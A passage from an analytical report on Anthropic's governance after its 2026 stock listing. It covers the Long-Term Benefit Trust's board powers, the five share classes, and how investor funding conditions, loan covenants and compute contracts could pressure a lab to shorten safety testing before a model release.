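With that seat vacant, the trust's directors no longer had a majority. There were three of them and three other directors, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

An earlier version of the charter gave investors more influence. Certain matters, which Anthropic listed in a confidential agreement, needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the preferred holders' director. The trust's four directors would have made up only 57 percent of a full board of seven, so they would have needed one more vote to approve a listed matter. The preferred holders' director could block such a matter only if fewer than five directors supported it. Without the list, outsiders couldn't tell whether the rule covered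 anything relevant to safety.

The charter as amended in September 2026 no longer contained this rule. Apart from the protection against dilution, it gave the preferred holders' director no special powers. The investors' rights agreement was private at the time, and loops suspected that it gave her other powers. The exhibits Rijo counted included an investors' rights agreement. In most such agreements, board approvals and rights to confidential information end when the company lists, but investors keep the right to have it register their shares for public sale.

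The listing also ended investors' separate vote for Razavi's seat, because their preferred stock converted. The founders then gained the deciding vote on all three seats outside the trust's control.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and only two carry a claim on the company's value. The table combines the description in Anthropic's registration statement with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

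| Class | Main holders | Share in the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (Founder LLC) | None | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
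| T | The LTBT | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more Class A shares can't reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of that vote. An investor who bought half of all the Class A stock would have only about 25 percent of the vote.

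Each founder can also give away 98 percent of their own stock and still have a say in how the founders' company votes. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that Anthropic designed the founders' stock partly to protect them from outside shareholder pressure.

The founders could lose control of a vote in a crisis if they disagree. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the founders' company must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders do, so public investors would decide the result. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if all of them vote, but six could split evenly over whether to accept a rescue. The founders would still have some influence as Class A holders, since each owns about 240 million of those shares, which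 together come to about a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei also has votes from charities that own shares, through two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the exhibits.

The founders' special share also disappears if the number of the seven founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a republished Reuters story, the board would then split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year. A hostile investor would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of an ordinary board with this structure. At Anthropic, the trust would still choose the majority, so an investor who won every other seat would not control the board.

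Anthropic has restricted its largest business partners through nonvoting shares and ownership caps. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives their expected stakes after the offering. Google's 13.7 percent is within its 14.99 percent cap, but Amazon's 14.7 percent is above its 12 percent cap, and the reason is unclear. The cap may count shares differently, for example by including those that Anthropic has promised to employees but not yet issued.

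Class N holders can still vote in some circumstances. Delaware law gives any class of stock, voting or not, a separate vote on a charter amendment that would harm that class's particular rights. Amazon and Google together probably own enough Class N stock to block such an amendment. Their shares would usually gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but those votes would be subject to the 49.9 percent limit while the founders' special share existed. A large shareholder would have much more influence after the founders had left.

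### What the trust can do about a model

The main power Anthropic's trust has over safety comes from choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be right, because the trust can replace the directors it elected, and those directors can overrule management. Some risk reports also need the trust's approval, but no trustee can simply cancel an ordinary launch.

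Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required it to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This gave the trustees time to act through the board. The board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both hold trust seats. Even so, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. The safety policy mostly leaves that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

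Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, Anthropic said in January 2026 when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. Trustees serve one-year terms. By October, one of the five seats was empty and Cuéllar was no longer among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed. The four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

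Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be better equipped to judge a rescue deal than to challenge a chief executive who says a model needs no further testing. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

### Who can amend, overrule or end the trust

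Published accounts of who can override the trust differ, largely because they describe different documents at different dates.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes failsafes that let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The majorities required would rise as the trust's power grew. At the time, the trust was still gaining board seats. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust's Class T stock let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

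According to an automated entry in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, holders of 75 percent of a defined pool of votes could amend the provisions on the trust until November 2025. An alternative route relied on majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. The pool excluded nonvoting preferred stock, so Amazon and Google could not have used nonvoting shares to help reach the 75 percent. The automated summary is weaker evidence than the charter, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own account.

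By October 2026, loops had found no provision in the amended charter that allowed other shareholders to override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's share to convert into an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

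The missing agreement became public three weeks later, when Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its registration statement. Mowshowitz's finding that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust comes from this filing, and it explains why Anthropic created Class E stock. His summary doesn't say how large an employee majority is needed. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties, so the founders' 50.1 percent is not enough by itself.

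The 2023 account and loops's reading are compatible, because a separate trust agreement can provide an override that the charter doesn't contain. The change in who holds that power is more important. In 2023 it belonged to a supermajority of shareholders, which could include venture investors. With the listing, it passed to founders and employees acting together.

| Action | Who can take it |
|---|---|
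| Replace a director whom the trust elected | The trust |
| Choose a new trustee | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Convert the trust's share into an ordinary one (charter before the listing) | The trust and supermajorities of several share classes |
| Overrule the trust after the listing | The founders and employees together |
| Sue to enforce the trust agreement | The trustees, Anthropic, the founders' company, or shareholders who meet the 10 percent and one-year tests |

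General corporate law offers few ways around these rules. The board must approve a charter amendment or a merger before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. The trust would also get a separate vote on any amendment that damaged the rights of its share. A merger might avoid that separate vote, because Delaware courts have allowed companies to change a class's rights through a merger without a class vote unless the charter clearly required one. But the trust's directors would still have to support the merger.

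Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone not bound by its mission. Reuters reported that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That protection is weaker than the trust because directors have wide discretion in balancing the public purpose against returns, and the new holder could choose directors who would balance them differently.

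### Could investors capture the trust in a crisis?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It said that Anthropic had not published the details and that nothing public showed the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. It also raised the concern that groups of shareholders could enforce the trust agreement.

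The concern about enforcement is the weaker of the two. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, cites an independent person as saying that such enforcement is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. A shareholder's right to ask a court to enforce an agreement does not include the power to change its terms. Investors could still use a lawsuit to slow the trustees down, but the 10 percent and one-year requirements would exclude nearly everyone, including a new rescue investor.

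The concern about an override was reasonable under the 2023 rules. Even then, the safety body's power was real because only a large supermajority could take it away, especially if the founders owned part of the stock needed to reach that threshold. Under the current structure, outside investors can't reach the threshold on their own, even by buying more Class A stock, and their Class N stock has no ordinary vote.

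This protects the trust from investors only as long as founders and employees want to protect it, and financial distress could change their minds. Many employees of a failing lab would stand to lose their jobs and much of their savings, so they might vote for an investor's offer to save the company on condition that it weakened the trust. Staff can side with a chief executive against a board with a safety mission, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so a safety researcher who left for a rival lab in protest would also lose a vote on the trust's future.

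The founders' incentives are less certain. They set up the trust, and they may care less about rescuing the share price because they have pledged most of their wealth to charity. But they also run the company, and might sincerely believe that its survival matters more for safety than the trust does. That belief would suit founders trying to raise money, though it could still be correct. The override then depends on whether all or most of the seven founders keep to their original plan under severe pressure.

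At OpenAI, where the nonprofit foundation controls the company's board, investors would have to persuade the foundation's directors instead.

### What a rescue investor could demand

Founders with voting control have surrendered it in a crisis. WeWork, an office-rental company, abandoned its stock market listing in September 2019 and soon nearly ran out of cash. Its co-founder, Adam Neumann, controlled it through shares with extra votes. In October, SoftBank, its largest investor, agreed to provide $5 billion in new financing and to bring forward another $1.5 billion. Neumann left the board and gave up his voting control. The deal also offered him a $185 million consulting fee and the chance to sell up to $970 million of stock, although SoftBank later withdrew the share purchase. SoftBank needed Neumann's agreement because of his extra votes, and it was able to bargain for it.

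Anthropic would be harder to take over this way. The founders' special share has no economic value and belongs to seven people collectively, and the trustees have no stock to sell. A rescue investor who wanted full control would need to win over either the trustees or both the founders and the employees.

Nasdaq rules would slow some deals but probably not stop them. A listed company generally needs a shareholder vote before privately selling discounted new stock equal to 20 percent or more of its existing shares. The founders could win that vote. Nasdaq can also waive the requirement if waiting for a vote would seriously endanger the company's finances and a committee of independent directors approves. A separate rule restricts new share issues that reduce existing shareholders' voting rights, so a rescue investor would find it harder to demand stock with extra votes.

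An investor may not need board seats to gain this control. Under section 122(18) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, Anthropic's board could sign an agreement giving the investor a veto over the budget, new borrowing and the choice of chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would have chosen most of the directors who approved the agreement, but they would be weighing it against insolvency. The trust would keep its share and its board seats, but its directors would need the investor's approval to dismiss a chief executive for releasing a model too early, or to pay for another six months of tests.

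## Conditional funding, convertible notes and loan covenants

An investor that has promised money but not yet paid it can withhold the money if the company fails to meet an agreed condition, even without a board seat or veto. Similarly, a lender can refuse further loans or demand early repayment if a borrower breaks a promise in the loan agreement. Both powers put economic pressure on a lab that delays a model, and they usually become available when the lab's results are already getting worse.

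### Money paid in stages

Investors often commit a large sum but pay it in stages, each conditional on a result such as a revenue figure or a working product. This lets them stop funding a failing project, and a company confident of success may get a better price by agreeing to these terms. But companies mostly miss these conditions in bad periods, when customers, banks and other investors are also pulling back.

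Suppose a lab has $6 billion in cash, spends $1 billion a month more than it earns, and will receive another $5 billion in three months if its revenue is on target. With that $5 billion, it can last eleven months. The lab then holds back a model for more safety testing, and lost sales raise its monthly shortfall to $1.5 billion. If it still receives the $5 billion, it can last a little over seven months, long enough for a six-month delay. If the lost sales also make it miss the revenue target, it runs out of money after four months.

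The harm depends partly on what the investor can do when a company misses a target. Some investors can cancel the payment, while others can only postpone it until the company catches up. Postponement can still do harm, because a lab that needs cash in March gains little from money that arrives in November.

### What Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) uses Anthropic's registration statement to describe two large funding promises of this kind made to the company. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of nonvoting preferred stock and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. The additional money depends on conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties and on targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the funding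 tied to the revenue targets. Anthropic said it had exceeded those targets in the past, and it had drawn none of the additional money by the end of June.

Published accounts put Google's conditional funding at either $20 billion or $30 billion, and the lower figure has better support. Zinner's account of the registration statement gives $20 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors found a $20.0 billion commitment to an unnamed private company in the filings of Google's parent, Alphabet. The $30 billion that Rijo reported probably includes the $10 billion that Google had already paid. If so, a missed revenue target could have affected at most $20 billion.

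Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) noted that any purchase would reduce the separate financing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google used the option in full, so about $10 billion of conditional funding should be left after this further reduction. The exchange is useful for a lab that may want to delay a model, because Anthropic can keep the cash from the stock sale whatever happens to revenue, whereas Google might have deferred the funding it replaced.

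Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's preferred stock under an agreement signed in April and promised to invest up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity. Now that Anthropic has listed, Amazon receives shares for each further investment until it reaches its ownership cap, and interest-free notes for any amount above the cap.

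Accounts differ on who has to meet Amazon's funding milestones. Zinner writes that Anthropic does, while Cape Fear Advisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, describes them as milestones for Amazon's deliveries. If only deliveries count, a safety delay wouldn't affect the funding. If Anthropic has to order or use a certain amount of capacity, holding back a model might delay its need for that capacity and therefore the funding.

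The chipmaker AMD promised a smaller amount, agreeing to buy up to $5.0 billion of stock under a hardware supply agreement, and bought $2.5 billion of that at the offering. Together, Google, Amazon and AMD might still provide about $27.5 billion, less than a quarter of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised in November from its offering and the private sale of shares to its suppliers. Losing all $27.5 billion today would not force Anthropic to release anything. The loss would matter much more after a year or two of heavy spending, since Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments at the end of the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

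### The deadlines behind OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 is the clearest known case of funding conditions changing how a lab is governed. Two groups of investors had set deadlines for it. The first group, buyers of OpenAI's October 2024 convertible notes, could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The New York Times reported instead that the investment would turn into debt. In either case, OpenAI would have owed money it had planned to treat as permanent capital.

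SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, set the more urgent deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and up to $30 billion in December. SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by 31 December 2025.

OpenAI therefore stood to lose $20 billion, almost enough to cover its operating loss for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors cites accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, which put that loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion.

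In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025 it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. On 28 October it completed a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' profits and kept the nonprofit in control. Fortune reported that Delaware's attorney general had issued a "statement of no objection", and that California's said he had won concessions on the use of charitable assets and on safety. Under Delaware's conditions, a safety committee of the nonprofit kept the power to halt a model's release. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December.

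The SoftBank condition explains the timing of the restructuring better than the decision to restructure. OpenAI had announced its plan three months before the SoftBank deal, and it wanted a structure that would let it raise far more than $40 billion. But the deadline put pressure on OpenAI to finish negotiating. If negotiations with the attorneys general had lasted until February, OpenAI would have had to ask SoftBank for more time, and SoftBank could have asked for something in return.

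The investors got the removal of the profit cap, which had limited their returns, and SoftBank paid even though the nonprofit kept control of the company. Two public officials with the legal power to block the deal had insisted on that control, so OpenAI could not have given it up to meet the deadline. A voluntary safety policy usually has no outside official with the power to block changes to it. An investor could make funding conditional on a new release process or a new chief executive, and the lab could agree without outside approval.

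A lab that relies on staged funding also depends on the investor's finances. SoftBank sold its entire $5.8 billion holding in Nvidia in October 2025 as it raised cash for OpenAI and other investments. If SoftBank's lenders had become nervous that autumn, OpenAI might have met the funding condition and still had to wait for its money.

### Broadcom's notes for chip rent

An Anthropic subsidiary has agreed to lease computing equipment from the chip designer Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years. Under a separate agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of the quarterly rent, which lets Anthropic postpone payment. According to Rijo, Anthropic can use the notes only for the rent, and Broadcom never hands over cash.

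If the rent were spread evenly, it would be about $6.3 billion a quarter, and $42 billion of notes would cover roughly twenty months. A lab could therefore keep these chips through a six-month safety delay while putting off about $12.5 billion in cash payments. It would still need cash for salaries, electricity and its other suppliers.

The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom capitalises the interest every quarter, adding it to the debt instead of collecting it in cash. After n quarters at an annual rate r, Anthropic owes P(1 + r/4)ⁿ on a note of size P.

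If the 9 percent rate compounds quarterly, Anthropic would owe $10 billion × 1.0225¹², or $13.06 billion, on $10 billion of notes after three years. At 13 percent, it would owe $10 billion × 1.0325¹², or $14.68 billion. Issuing the notes during a breach would cost an extra $1.62 billion. Notes already issued at 9 percent would apparently keep that rate, since the higher one depends on conditions at the time of issue.

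Because the interest is capitalised, Anthropic would pay nothing during the safety delay. The original rent and all the accumulated interest would fall due at maturity unless the notes had converted into shares. The executives in charge by then might need a successful launch to repay the notes, even if those who approved the delay had been well funded.

Anthropic has little reason to issue the notes while it can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Semafor reported that about $31 billion of other Broadcom-backed debt for Anthropic's chips would pay between 4.75 and 5 percent interest. Anthropic expected to issue no notes under the $42 billion agreement before its stock market listing, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story republished by KSL. If Anthropic later began paying rent with notes at 9 percent interest, outsiders could take it as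 a sign that cheaper loans were running out.

Broadcom's most serious right concerns the lease. According to KSL, Anthropic warned investors that if it missed payments or broke some of its other promises, much of the remaining rent could fall due at once, and it might not be allowed to use the $42 billion to pay that rent. Half of the full rent, for example, would be nearly $63 billion. Anthropic could issue notes at the higher rate in some cases of breach, but might be unable to use them for this bill, the only one large enough to threaten the company. In April 2026 it also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances.

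Broadcom would have good reasons to negotiate before going that far. It expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, and it would have to find another user for any chips it took back. But Broadcom is a seller as well as a lender, so in exchange for patience it might ask Anthropic to order more chips, which would raise the fixed costs of any later delay. Anthropic disclosed "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's two roles. Broadcom can also name another company to provide the financing, and that company might care only about repayment.

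### Amazon's right of set-off

Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through interest-free notes that were supposed to convert into shares. About $6.2 billion remained outstanding in 2026 because converting it all would have taken Amazon above its ownership cap. When the notes mature, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose set-off, which means deducting the debt from money Amazon owes Anthropic. Zinner reports that this right covers sums Amazon owes under certain commercial agreements.

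If Anthropic owed $5 billion on the notes, and Amazon owed Anthropic $6 billion under those agreements, Amazon could pay $1 billion and treat both debts as settled. Amazon would recover its money without waiting for Anthropic to find the cash or competing with other creditors. Anthropic would receive $5 billion less in cash, which it might have been counting on to pay staff and suppliers.

At present Amazon would much prefer shares to repayment. Its notes entitled it to about 1.84 billion shares at roughly $3.37 each, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and about 293 million of these shares were issued when part of the notes converted at the offering. The rest became new notes that convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. In proportion to the shares they cover, the new notes should have a principal of about $5.2 billion, but those shares were worth about $128 billion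 at the offering price of $83.

The shares would be worth more than the debt unless Anthropic's share price fell by about 96 percent. Below that level, the conversion price falls with the market price, so Amazon could still receive stock nominally worth about $5.2 billion. Amazon would do better to use set-off if it doubted that it could sell that much stock in a failing company. The set-off right is therefore harmless in most scenarios, including many bad ones, but in a collapse it would reduce Anthropic's income from Amazon, one of its most important business partners.

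### How one breach can spread

A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement. Some require routine acts, such as sending accounts to the lender, while others forbid the borrower to take on more debt or sell important assets. Financial covenants set numerical limits. A maintenance covenant requires the borrower to stay within a limit that is tested regularly, often every quarter. An incurrence covenant applies only when the borrower takes a specified action, such as borrowing more. A lab that delayed a model's release could breach a maintenance covenant as its revenue or cash fell, but the delay alone would not normally breach an incurrence covenant.

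A breach becomes an event of default if the borrower does not fix it within any period the agreement allows. The lender can then usually refuse new loans and accelerate existing ones, which means demanding full repayment at once. A secured lender can also seize the assets the borrower pledged. Lenders often waive the breach instead, in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter covenants. When many banks share a loan, those holding more than half of it can usually grant a waiver, but changing the amount or date of a payment generally requires every affected lender to agree.

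Under a cross-default clause, a default on one large enough debt counts as a default on another, even if the borrower has made every payment on the second. Lenders add the clause so that they can join negotiations early, before the borrower uses its remaining cash to pay other creditors.

For this reason, even Anthropic's bank debt matters. The exhibits that Rijo listed include a credit agreement, and in May 2025 the company announced a five-year revolving credit line of $2.5 billion, which it can draw on and repay as needed. Anthropic could easily repay that amount from the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz counted before the offering. But bank credit lines of this kind usually have cross-default clauses, so a dispute over another debt could close the line and bring a group of banks into the negotiations.

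OpenAI arranged a $4 billion revolving credit line in October 2024, but much of the borrowing that supports its business is on other companies' books. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's data-centre partners had borrowed, or were about to borrow, nearly $100 billion for projects connected to it. Lenders to those partners can press them to collect every payment OpenAI owes, but cannot declare OpenAI in default on the partners' loans.

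xAI, the maker of the Grok models, borrowed more like an ordinary risky company. It raised $5 billion of secured loans and notes in mid-2025, with reported interest of 12.5 percent on some of them, before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. An AI business inside a larger group can benefit from its parent's cash. If the parent guarantees the debt, or the group borrows together, trouble in another part of the group can also reach the AI business.

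Another set of lenders finances the chips that Anthropic leases. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a separate company called AI XPV Platform borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips for Anthropic and repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent under a five-year lease. Broadcom supports about $30 billion of the loans, and repayment of the other $4.5 billion depends more directly on Anthropic.

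In a second, larger arrangement, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. First-lien lenders have the first claim on the pledged assets. Second-lien debt ranks behind them, and Blackstone is providing the committed part of it. Broadcom is promising the new company support for the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the first-lien debt.

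If Anthropic stopped paying rent in either case, the lenders would first pursue the chips and Broadcom's support. Anthropic could then lose capacity it needs to serve customers. Broadcom's support gives the senior lenders less reason to panic, but it also increases Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic at a time when Anthropic might be asking Broadcom to accept notes in place of rent.

These lenders seem to have accepted less information than usual. In *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*, Semafor reported that some potential buyers of the chip debt that Broadcom did not support declined to invest because they had not seen detailed accounts. Lenders normally see such accounts, so Anthropic's ability to withhold them suggests it had a lot of bargaining power in 2026. Lenders will know more now that Anthropic is listed and has to publish accounts every quarter.

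Fast-growing labs also need careful definitions in their covenants. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic recorded a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 because the company's rising value made Amazon's right to convert its notes into shares worth more. A covenant that required a minimum accounting net worth, with no exception for such charges, could have put Anthropic in breach because its value had risen.

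### What lenders do after a breach

Studies of ordinary companies show that breaching a loan covenant can change how a business is run even if the lender never demands its money back. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts studied US companies whose loans between 1994 and 2005 required a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. Companies that breach covenants are often in trouble anyway, so comparing them with all other companies would confuse the lender's influence with the effects of a weak business. Chava and Roberts therefore compared companies just inside the covenant limit with those just outside it.

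After a breach, quarterly capital investment fell by about 1 percent of the company's capital, or roughly 13 percent of its previous rate. The fall was concentrated in companies where lenders had more reason to worry about managers' incentives or had less information. A lab that tells its lenders little may have more privacy in good times but face harder demands after a breach.

In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi searched the SEC filings of all US nonfinancial companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that 10 to 20 percent reported breaching a financial covenant in any given year. After a breach, companies made fewer acquisitions, cut capital spending, reduced their debts, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often. Many signed revised loan agreements with tighter restrictions. Operating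 results and share prices improved afterwards, and the economists concluded that lenders' actions had increased the value of the average company in breach.

The higher turnover of chief executives matters for safety pledges. Lenders have no votes, but they can make clear that they would grant a waiver more readily under different management. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make most decisions about whether a model is ready, so a lender with influence over management could affect releases without discussing them.

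The fall in investment could help or harm safety. An AI lab's nearest equivalent to capital spending is computing power, and a lender that insisted on less of it might slow the development of more dangerous models. But a lab with long compute contracts cannot cut that spending quickly, so it may first cut more flexible costs, such as staff, research with no immediate product and extra months of testing.

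Neither study measured spending on safety. The closest evidence comes from factories and other ordinary workplaces. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates at US companies rose with debt and after falls in cash flow, and declined when companies received more cash. Injuries cost employers money, yet companies short of cash still seem to have spent less on preventing them. A lab would bear only part of the cost if its model harmed the public, so it would have even less financial reason to protect its safety budget. However, testing an AI model is very different from maintaining a machine guard, and a few senior people at a lab can decide to protect that testing.

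AI labs also differ from the companies in the covenant studies. Most of those companies had regular bank loans and covenants based on their accounts. Many common covenants compare debt with profits, which would make little sense for a lab with OpenAI's 2025 losses, so lenders to such a lab would be more likely to require a minimum amount of cash. Anthropic hardly depends on bank credit. Its most powerful creditors are suppliers that also own shares in it, and they may accept a late payment to save a customer. The studies are a better guide to how creditors behave once a lab needs their consent than to how soon a lab will need it.

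### Could a safety delay cause the breach?

A safety delay could cause Anthropic to miss Google's revenue targets, although this might take some time. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If it then held back its next model and revenue stayed at $17.0 billion a quarter, revenue over the previous twelve months would still rise from $50.3 billion at the end of 2026 to $68.0 billion at the end of June 2027, because the smaller quarters of early 2026 would drop out of the total.

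If revenue instead fell by 10 percent in each quarter after the third, the figure for June 2027 would be about $58.5 billion. That would exceed the 2026 total but miss a target of $60 billion. A target of $80 billion, set on the assumption of rapid growth, would be missed in both cases, even if no customer left. Anthropic blacked out the actual targets, so outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to them.

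A twelve-month measure also recovers slowly, because two weak quarters stay in the figure for up to a year. Anthropic could finish its tests, release the model, win back its customers and still be below target for several months.

Other agreements would respond differently to a six-month delay:

| Agreement | How the delay could affect it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's remaining funding, about $10 billion | Lost sales could take revenue below a target | Google defers the money |
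| Amazon's $15 billion | Anthropic might need new capacity later, if its own use counts towards the milestones | The next $5 billion arrives later |
| Broadcom's lease and notes | No direct effect, unless Anthropic misses a payment or another obligation | New notes cost more, and much of the rent could fall due |
| Bank credit line | Falling cash could breach a minimum-cash covenant, if there is one | Banks stop lending or charge for a waiver |

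No published term makes a safety delay a breach in itself. A delay could lead to a breach by reducing revenue and cash, so a well-funded lab has a lot of room to delay. A careless release could also cause a breach if it led to lawsuits, regulatory penalties or the loss of large customers. Lenders that understood this would not always favour an early launch.

A lab can ask for a waiver before it misses a condition. Google might well grant one to Anthropic, because it owns about 13 percent of the company and sells it computing power, and would lose a good deal if Anthropic failed. But Google also makes competing models. It could ask for a larger compute order in return for the waiver, or defer the money while Anthropic was short of cash.

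Companies often act before they have to ask a lender for a waiver. In *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (2002), Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner found unusually few borrowers just below their covenant limits and unusually many at or just above them, which suggests that managers act to avoid a breach. They can do this through accounting choices or by changing the business itself. For an AI lab, bringing a launch forward into the current quarter would be one of the most effective ways to avoid a breach.

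## Minimum payments, cloud credits and termination in compute contracts

AI labs can owe far more to their computing suppliers than to their lenders. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt and had agreed to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Compute contracts determine how much a lab must keep paying while it holds back a model, and when the lab or its supplier can terminate.

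### Paying for unused capacity

A minimum payment, also called take-or-pay, is a sum a customer owes for computing capacity whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppliers ask for minimums because they have to build data centres and buy chips long before the customer pays for them. In return, the customer secures capacity that might otherwise go to a competitor, and often gets a lower price.

If the customer spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference, which is called a shortfall payment or "true-up". A lab that has promised to spend $10 billion in a year but uses only $7 billion worth of capacity pays another $3 billion and gets nothing for it.

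Until the lab's use reaches $10 billion, serving more customers adds almost nothing to its computing bill, so nearly all the revenue lost to a safety delay would have been extra cash. But the lab could run more safety tests on the idle chips without paying more for computing, though it would still have to pay its staff and any outside testers.

If a contract compares spending with the minimum every year, the lab has to make up a shortfall soon after a weak year, but if the comparison covers the whole contract, the lab can catch up once it has released the model. Anthropic has agreed to make shortfall payments to Google and Amazon, although Zinner notes that some adjustments and exceptions apply.

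### Late delivery and broken promises

A customer usually starts paying only when the supplier delivers the capacity, and a delivery condition sets out what happens if the supplier is late. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a contract in which Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. If SpaceX missed the delivery deadline of 30 September 2026, Google could, after another month, end the contract or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee.

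A delivery condition protects a lab from paying for an unfinished data centre. If the lab no longer wants the capacity, the condition helps only if the supplier is late. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. A lab with too few customers might welcome such a delay, though a growing lab would lose sales.

Most long contracts also allow termination for breach, which lets one side leave if the other breaks an important promise and doesn't fix it within an agreed time. A safety delay doesn't give the lab this right, because neither its decision to hold back a model nor a fall in its revenue is a breach by the supplier.

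If the lab stops paying, the supplier can usually suspend the service, end the contract and sue for the money. US courts have generally enforced take-or-pay clauses in energy contracts without asking the seller to prove that it lost money, because they read the contract as letting the buyer either take the gas or pay for it anyway. A court might well apply the same reasoning to computing power. Suspension could do more damage than a lawsuit, since the lab would lose the machines that serve its customers and perhaps those it was using to test the new model.

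### What Anthropic owes, and when it can leave

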